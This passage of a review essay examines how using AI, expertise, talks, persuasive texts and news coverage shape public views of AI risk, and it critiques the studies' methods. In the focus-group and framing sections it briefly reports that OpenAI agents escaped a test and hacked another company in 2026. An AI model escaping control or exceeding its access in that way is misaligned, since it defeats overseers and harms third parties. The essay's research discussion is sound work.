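| Jobs | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| Personal privacy and data security | 68% | 69% | 69% |

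The 25-point gap between heavy users and non-users on the country as a whole is much larger than its margin of error, which is about 10 points with 253 non-users and 483 heavy users. But the groups hardly differ on jobs and privacy, which are among the areas where Americans expect the most harm. This suggests that heavy users learn that AI is useful to them, but learn little about what employers will do with it or who will get their data. It's also possible that heavy users see more of the danger to jobs and privacy, but that their greater optimism cancels this out.

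Heavy users were also more likely to have heard at least a moderate amount about AI (91 percent, compared with about half of non-users). Comparing people who have heard a lot about AI with people who have heard little therefore partly means comparing users with non-users. If the first group were more hopeful, that wouldn't show that information about AI makes people hopeful.

The main problem in interpreting these figures is self-selection. People who like AI choose to use it and then come across more news and conversation about it, so heavy users would be more hopeful than non-users even if using AI changed nobody's mind.

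Self-selection can also widen the gap between the groups' views over time. Suppose 34 of 100 heavy users expect AI to harm the country, and 10 of them get fed up and use it less. Of the 90 who remain heavy users, 24, or 27 percent, are pessimists. The group now looks more hopeful although nobody has changed their mind. Something like this may have happened in 2026. Between the Annenberg Public Policy Center's winter and summer surveys, the share expecting a negative impact fell from 34 to 29 percent among heavy users and rose from 46 to 54 percent among non-users, while the national figure barely moved. These changes are small enough to be due to chance. Still, people did move between the groups, since the correlation between a person's two answers about how often they used AI was only 0.66.

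Age groups show the opposite relationship. In the summer survey, 15 percent of adults under 30 had not used AI in the past month, compared with 34 percent of people aged 65 and over. Yet 47 percent of the under-30s expected AI to have a negative impact on the country, compared with 30 percent of those 65 and over. Pew Research Center found the same pattern in February. Young people's worry about jobs could outweigh any optimism that comes from using AI.

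The country as a whole has also not become more enthusiastic as more people use AI. The share of Americans who had used ChatGPT more than doubled between 2023 and 2026. But according to Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time*, the share who were more excited than concerned about AI was 18 percent in 2021, 10 percent in 2023 and 9 percent in 2026. If using AI made people much more enthusiastic, this share should have grown, unless bad news about AI offset the effect.

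The Annenberg survey found that heavy users are more hopeful about AI, and Tully and colleagues found that people with low AI literacy are more open to it. These results would conflict if heavy users were also the people who understand AI best. The Annenberg survey has no knowledge test, so it can't show whether they are. In Tully and colleagues' Study 3, people who had used AI tools more often scored somewhat lower on the literacy test.

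### The public and AI experts

The largest gap in opinion is between the public and people who work on AI. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) surveyed 5,410 American adults in August 2024 and 1,013 experts between August and October of that year. The experts were U.S. residents who had been authors or speakers at 21 AI conferences, which covered business, policy and ethics as well as technical research. Nobody knows the exact makeup of this profession, so Pew could not weight the experts' answers, which represent only those who replied.

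| Opinion (2024) | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive impact on the United States over the next 20 years | 17% | 56% |
| AI will have a negative impact on the United States over the next 20 years | 35% | 15% |
| AI is likely to cause major harm to humans | 35% | 20% |
| Extremely or very concerned about job loss | 56% | 25% |
| Extremely or very concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI | 66% | 70% |
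| Extremely or very concerned about bias in decisions made by AI | 55% | 55% |
| AI will have a negative impact on elections | 50% | 61% |
| There will be fewer jobs for truck drivers | 33% | 62% |

*Several of these figures come from Pew Research Center's *Public and expert predictions for AI’s next 20 years*, a chapter of the same report.*

The experts were much more hopeful than the public overall but at least as worried about some dangers. For example, they were nearly twice as likely to expect job losses among truck drivers. Expertise therefore seems to affect which dangers people worry about as well as how much they worry.

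On the gravest danger from AI, laypeople see more risk than experts do, much as Slovic found with nuclear power. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) cites another comparison in which the American public thought large-scale risks from AI both more likely and more serious than experts did. But the experts who judged nuclear power could look at how many people it killed each year. No such figures exist for a disaster that has never happened, so AI experts have to rely on their own judgement, which makes their lower estimate less reassuring.

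The 39-point gap in optimism has causes besides knowledge. One is gender, since men are more optimistic about AI than women in both groups and most of the experts were men. Among the experts, 63 percent of men and 36 percent of women expected a positive impact, and the overall figure of 56 percent implies that about three-quarters of the experts were men. If half had been women, the overall figure would have been about 50 percent, so gender explains only a small part of the gap.

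Self-selection probably explains more. People who think AI will do great harm are less likely to build careers on it, and those who have built careers on it have reasons to think well of it. Seventy-six percent of the experts expected AI to benefit them personally, compared with 24 percent of the public. Where experts work also matters. Sixty percent of those at colleges and universities had little or no confidence that companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39 percent of those at private companies. Both groups are experts, so a difference in knowledge probably doesn't explain the gap.

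The experts' answers are also two years old. In February 2026 the center asked the public a similar question, about AI's impact on society instead of the country, and 16 percent expected it to be positive. The experts' views may have shifted more than the public's, in either direction, because they follow the technology more closely.

In 2025, Loakman and Lin compared the views of 76 AI researchers and professionals with those of 212 members of the public, mostly Europeans. They recruited people through university email lists and social media, so their percentages are only a rough guide. Thirty-one percent of the practitioners, but only 4 percent of the public, thought companies should be allowed to train AI on publicly available material without the copyright holders' explicit consent. Loakman and Lin suggest that practitioners may have a conflict of interest, because easy access to data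 helps their careers, while many other people fear that AI will replace them. The disagreement probably has more to do with interests and values than with knowledge, since knowing how companies train a model doesn't settle whether they should have to ask permission first.

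## What happens when people are given arguments about AI danger?

Comparing well-informed people with others does not show what effect the information itself has. A more direct method is to question people before and after giving them an argument, an article or a warning. Researchers and campaigners have done this with AI risk since late 2022, mostly with American participants.

When people answer the same questions before and after getting a message, their answers may change because they guess what the researcher hopes to see, think harder the second time, or are surrounded by people who seem alarmed. Researchers therefore randomly assign some people to a control group that answers the same questions without getting the message. If concern rises by 9 points among people who read an article and by 3 points in the control group, the article accounts for about 6 points of the rise. Many studies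 of messages about AI risk have no control group, so they may overstate the messages' effect.

### A talk at Harvard University

On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a public talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He spent about 13 minutes summarizing the case that sufficiently advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments he had collected beforehand. One was that language models learn from human writing and may therefore be better at interpreting human values. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

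*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports how opinions in the room changed. Of about 180 attendees, 129 filled in an anonymous questionnaire before the talk and 113 afterwards. The 89 who filled in both could be matched. The main question was how likely it is that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Attendees chose one of seven probability ranges, from under 5 percent to above 95 percent, and Kestin and Soares used the midpoint of each range in their calculations.

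The median estimate rose from 50 to 70 percent, while the mean rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. The median makes the change look larger because people answered in 20-point ranges, so it could only move in steps of 20 points. A few people near the middle were enough to move it from the 40-to-60 range before the talk to the 60-to-80 range afterwards. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher one and 6 gave a lower one.

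How much people moved depended on how much they had already heard or read about the subject, by their own account:

| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Unchanged | Moved down | Mean change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |
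| All | 89 | 33% | 61% | 7% | +6 |

*One person who had heard nothing at all is included only in the last row.*

The share of attendees who were very or completely confident in their estimates also rose, from 17 to 28 percent, and confidence rose most among people with little prior familiarity. The share who agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 93 to 96 percent, and the share who strongly agreed rose from 73 to 85 percent.

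The upward movement is unlikely to be due to chance. Among those who knew a little, nine people changed their answer and all nine moved up. If each had been equally likely to move either way, this would happen once in 512 times. But this doesn't show that the arguments caused the change, because social pressure would also have moved people up. They answered the question again just after spending an hour in a room with a speaker who believes the danger is grave. The poll was anonymous, which reduces the pressure, but people can also want to agree with a speaker they liked. A control group would have helped to separate these effects. The organizers could have created one by admitting a random half of those who signed up and questioning the other half at the same times.

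The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and 93 percent already agreed with the statement about global priority before it began, compared with 70 percent of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. Self-selection doesn't explain why estimates rose during the evening, but it makes it hard to say how the talk would affect people who would never have gone. Another 40 people answered only before the talk. If some of them left because it did not convince them, the answers of the 89 who remained would overstate the talk's effect on the whole audience.

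The wording of the question also pushed the estimates up, because attendees had to assume that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention". Suppose an attendee puts the chance of catastrophe at 70 percent if nobody intervenes and 5 percent if governments do, and thinks intervention is twice as likely as not. Her overall estimate is about 27 percent, but she would answer 70. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that the estimates are therefore not comparable with the median of 5 percent that AI researchers gave in 2023 to a similar question without this assumption. Attendees were given the same assumption both times they answered, so it probably doesn't explain why their estimates rose.

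Soares gave the talk and co-wrote the study, and Kestin ran the conversation, so neither was a neutral judge of whether the talk worked, though they list most of these limits themselves.

The result for experts is the weakest in the table. Even if the ten experts had been as likely to move up as the people who knew a great deal, there would be an 8 percent chance that none of them did. Two experts moved down, which is too few to show that experts became less worried. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have got more out of the counterarguments, which is possible but untested.

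### News stories and three-minute texts

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to make the public aware of extinction risks, ran some of the earliest tests. *Paper summary* describes a study in which Alexia Georgiadis tested how well communication about existential risk from AI worked on the American and Dutch public. The group's *AI x-risk in the news* reports a larger follow-up from April 2023, in which 350 Americans each read an article or watched a video from The Economist, Time, CNN, CNBC or Fox News. There were seven items, each assigned to 50 people.

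Participants named three events that could cause human extinction in the next century, both before and after seeing their item. About 30 to 52 percent showed greater awareness of AI as a danger, depending on the item. The average probability they gave to extinction rose by 4 to 11 points, and their concern rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10.

All 350 people saw a story about AI danger, so there was no control group. People who have just read that AI could end humanity will naturally think of AI when asked to name possible causes of extinction. Their answers show that they remember the article more than that they believe it. The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. A commenter on the earlier study pointed out that its American participants were quite liberal and educated, and that 74 percent had voted for Joe Biden over Donald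 Trump.

The two Fox News items had the smallest effect on awareness, and participants trusted Fox News least, so the Observatory concluded that stories from more trusted sources have more effect. The evidence for this is weak. With 50 people per item, the 22-point difference between the best and worst results has a margin of error of about 19 points. Picking out the best and worst of seven items also exaggerates the gap. And the stories differed in content, length and format, so trust may not be the reason.

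The study also shows how few people had thought about the danger. Before seeing any item, 6.9 percent of participants mentioned AI in December 2022 and 12.3 percent in April 2023. The Observatory describes this as growth of 178 percent, but it is growth of 78 percent. According to the Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, its later surveys found that 24 percent and then 34 percent of Americans were aware of existential risk from AI. These figures are rough, since *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports that some participants did not take the questions seriously or contradicted themselves.

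In *Effective AI Outreach*, Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, gave 100 Americans one of four much shorter texts. One reported that experts are concerned, and another explained that AI systems can take their goals too literally. A third compared humans facing superintelligent AI to an eight-year-old in charge of adults, and the last told a story about people gradually losing control of AI. Participants took three minutes on average to read the text and answer the questions. Afterwards, 79 percent said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks and 81 percent said they were more supportive of federal regulation.

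Wilson calls this a definitive finding, but the questions made a large effect likely. He asked people whether the text had changed their concern, without measuring their concern before they read it. They could choose from one answer for "less", one for "no change" and three for "more", scored from −1 to 3. Someone answering at random would choose "more" 60 percent of the time and score 1.0 on average. The participants averaged 1.5 for concern and 1.7 for regulation, which is higher than random but much less impressive than 79 and 81 percent sound. In addition, 20 of the 100 participants were Wilson's friends and family, some of whom had heard him talk about AI risk for months.

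The story about losing control had the highest average for concern (1.88) and the text about literal goals the lowest (1.24). With 25 people per text, Wilson could not rule out that the four texts worked equally well. In one text, Wilson also made the doubtful claim that people who know more about AI are generally more concerned about its catastrophic risks. The AI experts Pew surveyed in 2024 were less likely than the public to expect major harm.

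*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested whether a short warning changes how people respond to an AI. Participants answered questions about their beliefs on a topic, and a randomly chosen group then received a general warning about AI persuasion. Everyone then talked with a language model that tried to change their mind, for at least three exchanges, and answered the questions again. The warning helped protect people against the persuasion. This design is more informative than asking people whether a text made them more worried, though the study covers only one danger of AI.

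### Which dangers make people want to act?

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested which AI dangers campaigners should talk about if they want people to take political action. The survey of 1,063 Americans, run on October 20 and 21, 2025, used 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the person picked the one that would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a local representative, and the one that would make them least likely to.

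Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by messages about children, while those about existential risk scored lowest overall. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most demographic groups, but it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Scores varied least among messages about children, so the exact wording seemed to matter less for that theme.

The method, called maximum difference scaling, forces people to choose, so they can't rate everything as important. But it shows only how messages compare with one another. If all 18 messages made people more likely to sign a petition, or if none did, the ranking could be the same. The test had no control group and did not measure whether anyone acted, so it can't show that existential risk messages are "ineffective", as Trippenbach and colleagues call them. Each theme also had only three messages, so one bad message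 could lower its score. A message about an AI therapist did this to the mental health theme.

Trippenbach and colleagues explain the result with three ideas from psychology: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate how fast exponential growth is, and engage more easily with things that relate to their own lives. The researchers acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms apply to AI. They also suspect that people already active in AI safety are unusually able to engage with messages about death, which may help explain why the topic of extinction can fill a lecture hall at Harvard even though it came last in a national test.

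People who choose the jobs message as the most motivating might still do nothing political about it. In the focus groups that accompanied the study, people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected the risk of losing them with politics. They often thought it was up to them to retrain.

A newer study suggests that messages can include extinction if it comes at the right point. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) reports on two rounds of focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women in July and August 2026. In these dial tests, people turned a dial as they listened to show their reactions from moment to moment. Messages worked with all four groups when they began with current problems such as jobs, data centers and harm to children, moved on to OpenAI's agents escaping from a test and hacking another company, and ended with possible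 future catastrophes.

Focus groups are too small to show how common a reaction is, and the dial test had no control group. Still, both studies suggest that starting with present harms works better. Their findings differ on whether to go on to catastrophe, and only an experiment could settle this, for example by giving randomly assigned groups the same messages in a different order. The real events that Engagious used had not happened when Trippenbach and colleagues ran their test, so warnings about AI acting on its own may have become less abstract since then.

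### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics think extinction warnings do harm even when people believe them, because the warnings draw attention away from problems AI is already causing, such as biased decisions, misinformation and lost jobs. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) summarizes the argument that, because talent, money and attention are limited, whatever goes to an unlikely catastrophe is lost to people who are suffering now, many of them in marginalized groups.

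The argument that talk of AI doomsday distracts from present risks became prominent in 2023, after AI experts published their statement on extinction. That year a Nature editorial urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today" (quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to it). In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, says he regrets taking part in a survey that asked AI researchers about extinction. He calls such vague ideas a distracting smokescreen.

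Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of this argument in three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. Participants were American, except in Study 2, which also included British people. After registering their hypotheses, Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned people to read nothing or to read five headlines with short introductions about extinction, present harms or the benefits of AI. To keep the style the same across topics, they used real headlines that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of The New York Times. Participants then rated what AI is capable of causing, how likely this is within ten years, and how significant its impact would be.

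| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change with extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
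| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses, so three or four would look significant at the usual 5 percent level even if the headlines did nothing. They adjusted the p-values upward to account for this.

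Extinction headlines made people think AI was somewhat more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not seem to distract people from present harms, since ratings of those harms rose in six of seven comparisons, though usually by an amount that could be due to chance. In all groups, participants thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

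The exception is the impact of present harms in Study 2, which fell by 0.42 points and only just missed significance after the adjustment. This is the paper's best evidence for the critics, but Study 3 did not confirm it. Based on the published figures, the true change in Study 3 was probably between −0.2 and +0.4, so a fall as large as the one in Study 2 is unlikely among its participants. The studies also differed in method, since people in Study 2 rated one randomly chosen statement per category and those in Study 3 rated all of them. Hoes and Gilardi report no consistent evidence of distraction, which is a more careful conclusion than their title.

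The experiments also leave out some ways in which extinction stories could distract people from present harms. The control group saw no headlines, so the results show the effect of adding extinction stories to everything else a person reads. But a newspaper that prints an extinction story may drop one about biased hiring software to make room for it. Comparing readers of extinction headlines with readers of headlines about present harms would be closer to that case. The questions also named the present harms, so they could not measure how readily people think of those harms unprompted, and people can think about bias less while still believing it is serious.

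The biggest remaining disagreement is about institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the result counts against a simple version of the distraction argument for individuals, but notes that it leaves open the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Critics have continued to make the argument about institutions since the experiments appeared. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), for example, claims that extinction warnings divert policy attention and funding, and treats them more as ideology than as science. A survey of the public could not refute this claim, because a politician may remember only extinction from a briefing, and not bias, even if voters worry about both.

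The claim that talk of extinction draws institutions away from present harms needs evidence. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the argument into steps and questions each one. For example, critics say that talk of extinction increases hype and investment. But ChatGPT's success could have attracted the investment, and the rapid development that followed could have made more people worry about extinction. Even if warnings did increase investment, this would not necessarily reduce the effort put into addressing present harms.

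It is hard to tell whether warnings about extinction change which AI problems governments address. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in late 2023, five months after the extinction statement, covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as more extreme dangers. The British government's AI Safety Summit, held days later, concentrated on the most advanced systems. Nobody knows what either would have looked like without the warnings. Researchers could get better evidence by randomly assigning legislative staff briefings with or without a passage on extinction and recording which problems the staff later raise.

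Some people who take extinction seriously welcomed the results. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* accepts the finding but objects to Hoes calling these concerns "sci-fi doom" when she announced the study online. It adds that any bias she had was against the people whose case the result helped, which is a fair reason to trust the result a little more. Hoes was cautious in a University of Zurich statement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones.

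### Do the effects last?

None of these studies of messages about extinction shows whether people still held their new opinions a few weeks later. Kestin and Soares questioned their audience on the same evening, and Wilson within minutes. Hoes and Gilardi used new participants for each study. The Existential Risk Observatory acknowledges that it measured only short-term effects.

The closest evidence comes from research on persuasion about other subjects. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI systems and skilled human persuaders used text conversations to try to change people's attitudes or get them to donate to Save the Children. When the researchers contacted the same people again in September 2026, 14 percent of the AI's original effect on attitudes remained. About four and a half months after the conversations about donating, neither the AI nor professional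 fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

If the 6-point rise at Harvard faded as much, less than one point would be left. It might fade less, since people may remember a one-hour event with friends longer than a text conversation with a stranger. It could also grow, since someone who leaves a talk with new questions might read more about the subject, and the news of summer 2026 would have reminded attendees of what they had heard.

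Such small effects are also hard to measure. People's probability estimates vary widely, with a plausible standard deviation of 30 points. To detect a remaining effect of one point reliably, researchers would then need about 14,000 people in the group that gets the message and as many in the control group. They would need fewer if they also asked everyone beforehand and compared changes, but an audience of 89 would still be much too small. A study that small could still show whether a large effect had survived, which nobody knows yet.

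### Newcomers and the already informed

Of these studies, only the Harvard one compares newcomers with people who already knew the arguments. It found that people who had heard less changed their views more. A simple explanation is that an argument changes people's minds mostly the first time they hear it. Suppose two people each put the chance of catastrophe at 50 percent, or odds of 1 to 1. One hears a new argument that she finds strong enough to double the odds, so she moves to 2 to 1, or 67 percent. The other has already taken the argument into account, so he stays at 50 percent, and both could be reasoning equally well.

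But if the arguments raise people's estimates and the effect lasts, those who had already heard a lot about AI risk should have given higher estimates than newcomers to begin with. Yet familiarity was not significantly linked to estimates before the talk, and afterwards the less familiar people gave higher ones. People who keep reading may also find good objections and settle on a lower estimate, or their initial alarm may fade. Self-selection could explain the result too, because someone who knows little about AI risk and still goes to a talk about extinction is probably already worried.

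The way Kestin and Soares measured familiarity may also have exaggerated the pattern. They waited until after the talk to ask people how much they had heard before that day. People who had just changed their minds might conclude that they had known little before, while people whose opinions had not changed might feel that they had known it all along. Asking the question before the talk would have avoided this.

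The other studies are compatible with the pattern but provide little further evidence for it. Most of the Observatory's participants in 2023 did not think of AI as a cause of extinction until they read about it, so there were too few informed people to compare with the newcomers. Hoes and Gilardi found modest average effects in a much larger sample, but their published results do not separate people by what they already knew.

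It is also unclear whether newcomers are open to arguments about AI danger in particular or to any argument they haven't heard before. Wilson and the Observatory gave people only the case for worry. At Harvard, the counterarguments came from the moderator, after a talk by someone who has written a book making the case for worry. An experiment could give half of a group of newcomers the best case that AI will end humanity and the other half the best case that it will not. Both halves might move, in opposite directions, in which case the gains in concern would depend largely on which argument people heard first.

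## What have news media told the public about AI risk?

Most people are more likely to come across the subject of AI danger in the news than in a talk or an experiment. Researchers study AI news through content analysis, in which they collect articles, sort them into categories by fixed rules and count the results. Their studies cover news up to mid-2025, mostly from American and British outlets. It is harder to establish how this coverage affected public opinion, though communication researchers have theories about its possible effects.

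### Agenda-setting, framing and social amplification

Agenda-setting is the influence of news coverage on which issues people think are important. The communication researchers Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw introduced the theory in 1972. They had found that the issues undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, considered most important in the 1968 presidential campaign closely matched the issues the news covered most. For AI, the theory predicts that more coverage will lead more people to name AI when a pollster asks about the country's main problems, but it does not predict whether they will be for or against AI.

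Framing means presenting an issue in a way that emphasizes some aspects of it. A newspaper can describe the same chatbot as a business success, a scientific advance or a threat to office jobs, and each description suggests a different problem and remedy. But Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) point out in *Disappointment or hype?* that readers rarely adopt a frame unchanged, and that their education, values and experience of the subject affect how they respond to it.

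In 1988, the geographer Roger Kasperson, Paul Slovic and other colleagues published a theory called the social amplification of risk. It tries to explain why some dangers that experts consider small cause great public alarm, while some larger ones cause little. In their account, information about a danger passes through scientists, journalists, public agencies and groups of friends, who can each make the danger seem greater or smaller. The public's reaction then has its own effects, such as new laws or distrust of a whole industry. For example, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania killed nobody at the time, but it turned many Americans against nuclear power and led to stricter regulation.

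Researchers would study the escape of OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026 differently depending on which theory they used. An agenda-setting researcher would count the stories about it and check whether more people then named AI as a major problem. A framing researcher would check whether journalists presented it as a security lapse or as a sign that people could lose control of AI. A social amplification researcher would also look at later effects, such as whether people came to distrust AI companies that had nothing to do with the escape.

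### Coverage before ChatGPT

AI was a minor subject in the American press until the mid-2010s. Vicsek and colleagues counted the articles that a news database listed under AI in The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal from 2010 to 2024. The number was very small until 2015, rose from 2016 and peaked in 2019, before most people had heard of chatbots. It then fell, and rose again much more steeply in 2023.

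*Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers* (Chuan, Tsai and Cho, 2019) studied the first of these rises. The researchers searched USA Today, The New York Times, the Los Angeles Times, the New York Post and The Washington Post for articles that mentioned artificial intelligence between January 2009 and September 2018. They drew a random sample of 399, in proportion to how much each paper published each year, and three trained graduate students coded the articles.

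Of these articles, 52.9 percent named at least one benefit of AI and 47.6 percent at least one risk. This lead is thin. In a more detailed breakdown, 96 articles discussed only benefits and 89 only risks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The sample also mostly describes one newspaper, since The New York Times published about two-thirds of the articles found. (The published total of 2,485 articles is 274 more than the counts for the five papers add up to. The Los Angeles Times had exactly 274, so the total probably includes it twice.)

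The coders also rated how specifically each article discussed a risk or benefit. Articles discussed misuse, ethical problems, job loss, privacy and technical shortcomings more specifically than any type of benefit. The threat to human existence was among the risks they discussed least specifically. A regular reader could therefore have learned a fair amount about how AI might threaten privacy, but probably little about why anyone expected it to threaten humanity.

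Tone depended heavily on an article's subject. About a third of the articles in the sample were mainly about business, and 51 of these discussed only benefits, compared with 15 that discussed only risks. Articles mainly about threats never discussed benefits alone. The share of articles that touched on ethics rose from 8 percent in 2017 to 27 percent in 2018.

British coverage of AI at the time centered on companies. *An Industry-Led Debate*, a 2018 factsheet by Brennen, Nielsen and Philip Howard, analyzed eight months of AI reporting in six mainstream outlets. Nearly 60 percent of the articles were about new industry products, announcements and initiatives, according to *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources* by the Reuters Institute, the University of Oxford journalism research center that published the factsheet. Journalists often presented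 AI as a solution to problems from cancer to coffee delivery, and seldom asked whether it was the best one. They did cover some risks, with left-leaning outlets emphasizing discrimination, bias and privacy, and right-leaning outlets emphasizing economics and geopolitics.

The main part of the study by Vicsek and colleagues covers July 2021 to June 2022, the last full year before ChatGPT. They selected 208 articles from their three newspapers that mentioned AI as a subject in the title or first paragraph. Three graduate students coded 40 features of each article, including its sources and whether it stressed benefits or costs, and their coding agreed closely.

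Benefits dominated 46 percent of the articles and costs 37 percent, but this lead comes entirely from The Wall Street Journal, which published nearly half of the sample:

| Newspaper | Articles | Benefits dominate | Costs dominate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Wall Street Journal | 100 | 58% | 27% |
| The New York Times | 60 | 38% | 43% |
| The Washington Post | 48 | 29% | 50% |
| The Times and the Post together (calculated) | 108 | 34% | 46% |

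Few articles in any of the newspapers used the language of hype, such as comparing AI to the discovery of fire. Disappointment was more common. One New York Times article, for instance, presented IBM's Watson, which had once beaten human champions on a quiz show, as a warning about inflated promises. Terms such as "superintelligence" almost never appeared, and the articles that used them tended to criticize them as unrealistic.

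This negative coverage did not always warn of danger. The most common complaint, made in 53 percent of the articles, was that AI did not work well enough. An article about a clumsy chatbot is critical of AI, but it also makes dangerously powerful AI seem remote. Only five of the 208 articles mentioned mass job losses, and some articles welcomed AI's slow progress because it would preserve jobs.

### Coverage after ChatGPT

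ChatGPT changed both the amount and the tone of news coverage of AI, but it changed the amount more. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, compared coverage in the six months before its release on November 30, 2022, with the six months after. They collected 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites (eight American, five British and five Indian), including the BBC, CNN, Fox News, the Daily Mail and The Times of India.

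The results show an average of 132 articles a month before the release and 842 after it, just over six times as many, although the abstract describes a tenfold rise in media attention. Even the sixfold figure may be somewhat too high, because the researchers found the articles through Google, which may favor recent pages.

To measure talk of danger, they used a program that labels words by the kind of situation they describe. For example, "warn" implies someone who warns and something they warn about. They chose 19 labels related to danger, covering words for things such as risk, theft and weapons. The share of articles with at least one of these labels in a sentence about AI rose from 37.7 to 44.8 percent, and the relative frequency of words for warning tripled.

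Because both the number of AI articles and the share with such language rose, the sites published roughly 300 of these articles in the first six months and 2,260 in the next six. If the share had stayed at 37.7 percent, they would still have published about 1,900 in the second period. Coverage of AI danger therefore grew mainly because the sites published far more about AI overall.

An automated count doesn't distinguish dangers that AI causes from those it helps prevent, so it would include an article about AI that detects weapons. Two of the researchers therefore read 200 sentences with danger-related labels from each period to judge whether AI was the source of the danger. One judged that it was in 35 percent of the earlier sentences and 64 percent of the later ones, and the other found 31 and 67.5 percent. Many of the later sentences were about fraud or other specific abuses, but the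 share that mentioned only broad or unspecified threats also roughly doubled. The vagueness that Chuan and colleagues found in talk of extinction seems to have persisted as coverage became more alarmed.

Both before and after the release, about 1.9 percent of articles mentioned AI that could match people at most tasks, though the number of such articles rose from 15 to 100.

Coverage in leading newspapers in other countries was also more skeptical than accusations of hype suggest. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes João Magalhães and Rik Smit's study of The New York Times, De Volkskrant in the Netherlands and Folha de S.Paulo in Brazil from June 2020 to September 2023. Writers in all three newspapers commonly compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change. They treated its arrival as unavoidable and its consequences as uncertain, which Magalhães and Smit call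 "open-ended technological inevitability".

Magalhães thinks that presenting AI as inevitable served the interests of large technology companies, and that journalists should have given more space to people who want to resist the technology. Coverage that presents AI as inevitable can still contain many warnings, because a technology can seem both inevitable and terrible. Counting articles can't show whether journalists should have given critics more space, because that depends on the purpose of journalism.

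The technology press was more favorable. *A Longitudinal Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Coverage in Technology-Focused News Media* (2025) covers 22,230 articles from ten outlets, including Wired and TechCrunch, from 2006 to July 2024. A language model trained on Twitter posts rated the emotional tone of each article. The tone was generally positive. After 2022, the proportions of positive and negative sentiment both grew, while neutral language declined.

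*The Artificial Intelligence Narrative* extends the record to July 2025 with 20,581 headlines from the previous twelve months. Its sentiment analysis classed 18.3 percent as positive, 5.1 percent as negative and the rest, about three-quarters, as neutral. Two of the five main themes were stocks and investment and the growth of the AI market. Much of the positive tone may therefore come from financial news, such as headlines about rising chip sales, rather than from coverage of safety.

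The risks that journalists mention also vary by country. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) sorted articles from several countries into risk categories from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The share of articles in each category differed between countries by more than chance would explain, except for privacy and security. Findings about American and British news may therefore not hold elsewhere.

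These studies all end before the summer of 2026, so they don't show how journalists covered the escaped agents or the calls for a slowdown, or whether coverage became more alarmed again.

### Hype, doom or restraint?

Critics accuse the press of both repeating the AI industry's promises and spreading doom, while some researchers find its coverage mostly restrained. All three can be true because the studies cover different outlets and years and measure different things.

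| Study | Period | What it counts | Favorable | Unfavorable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
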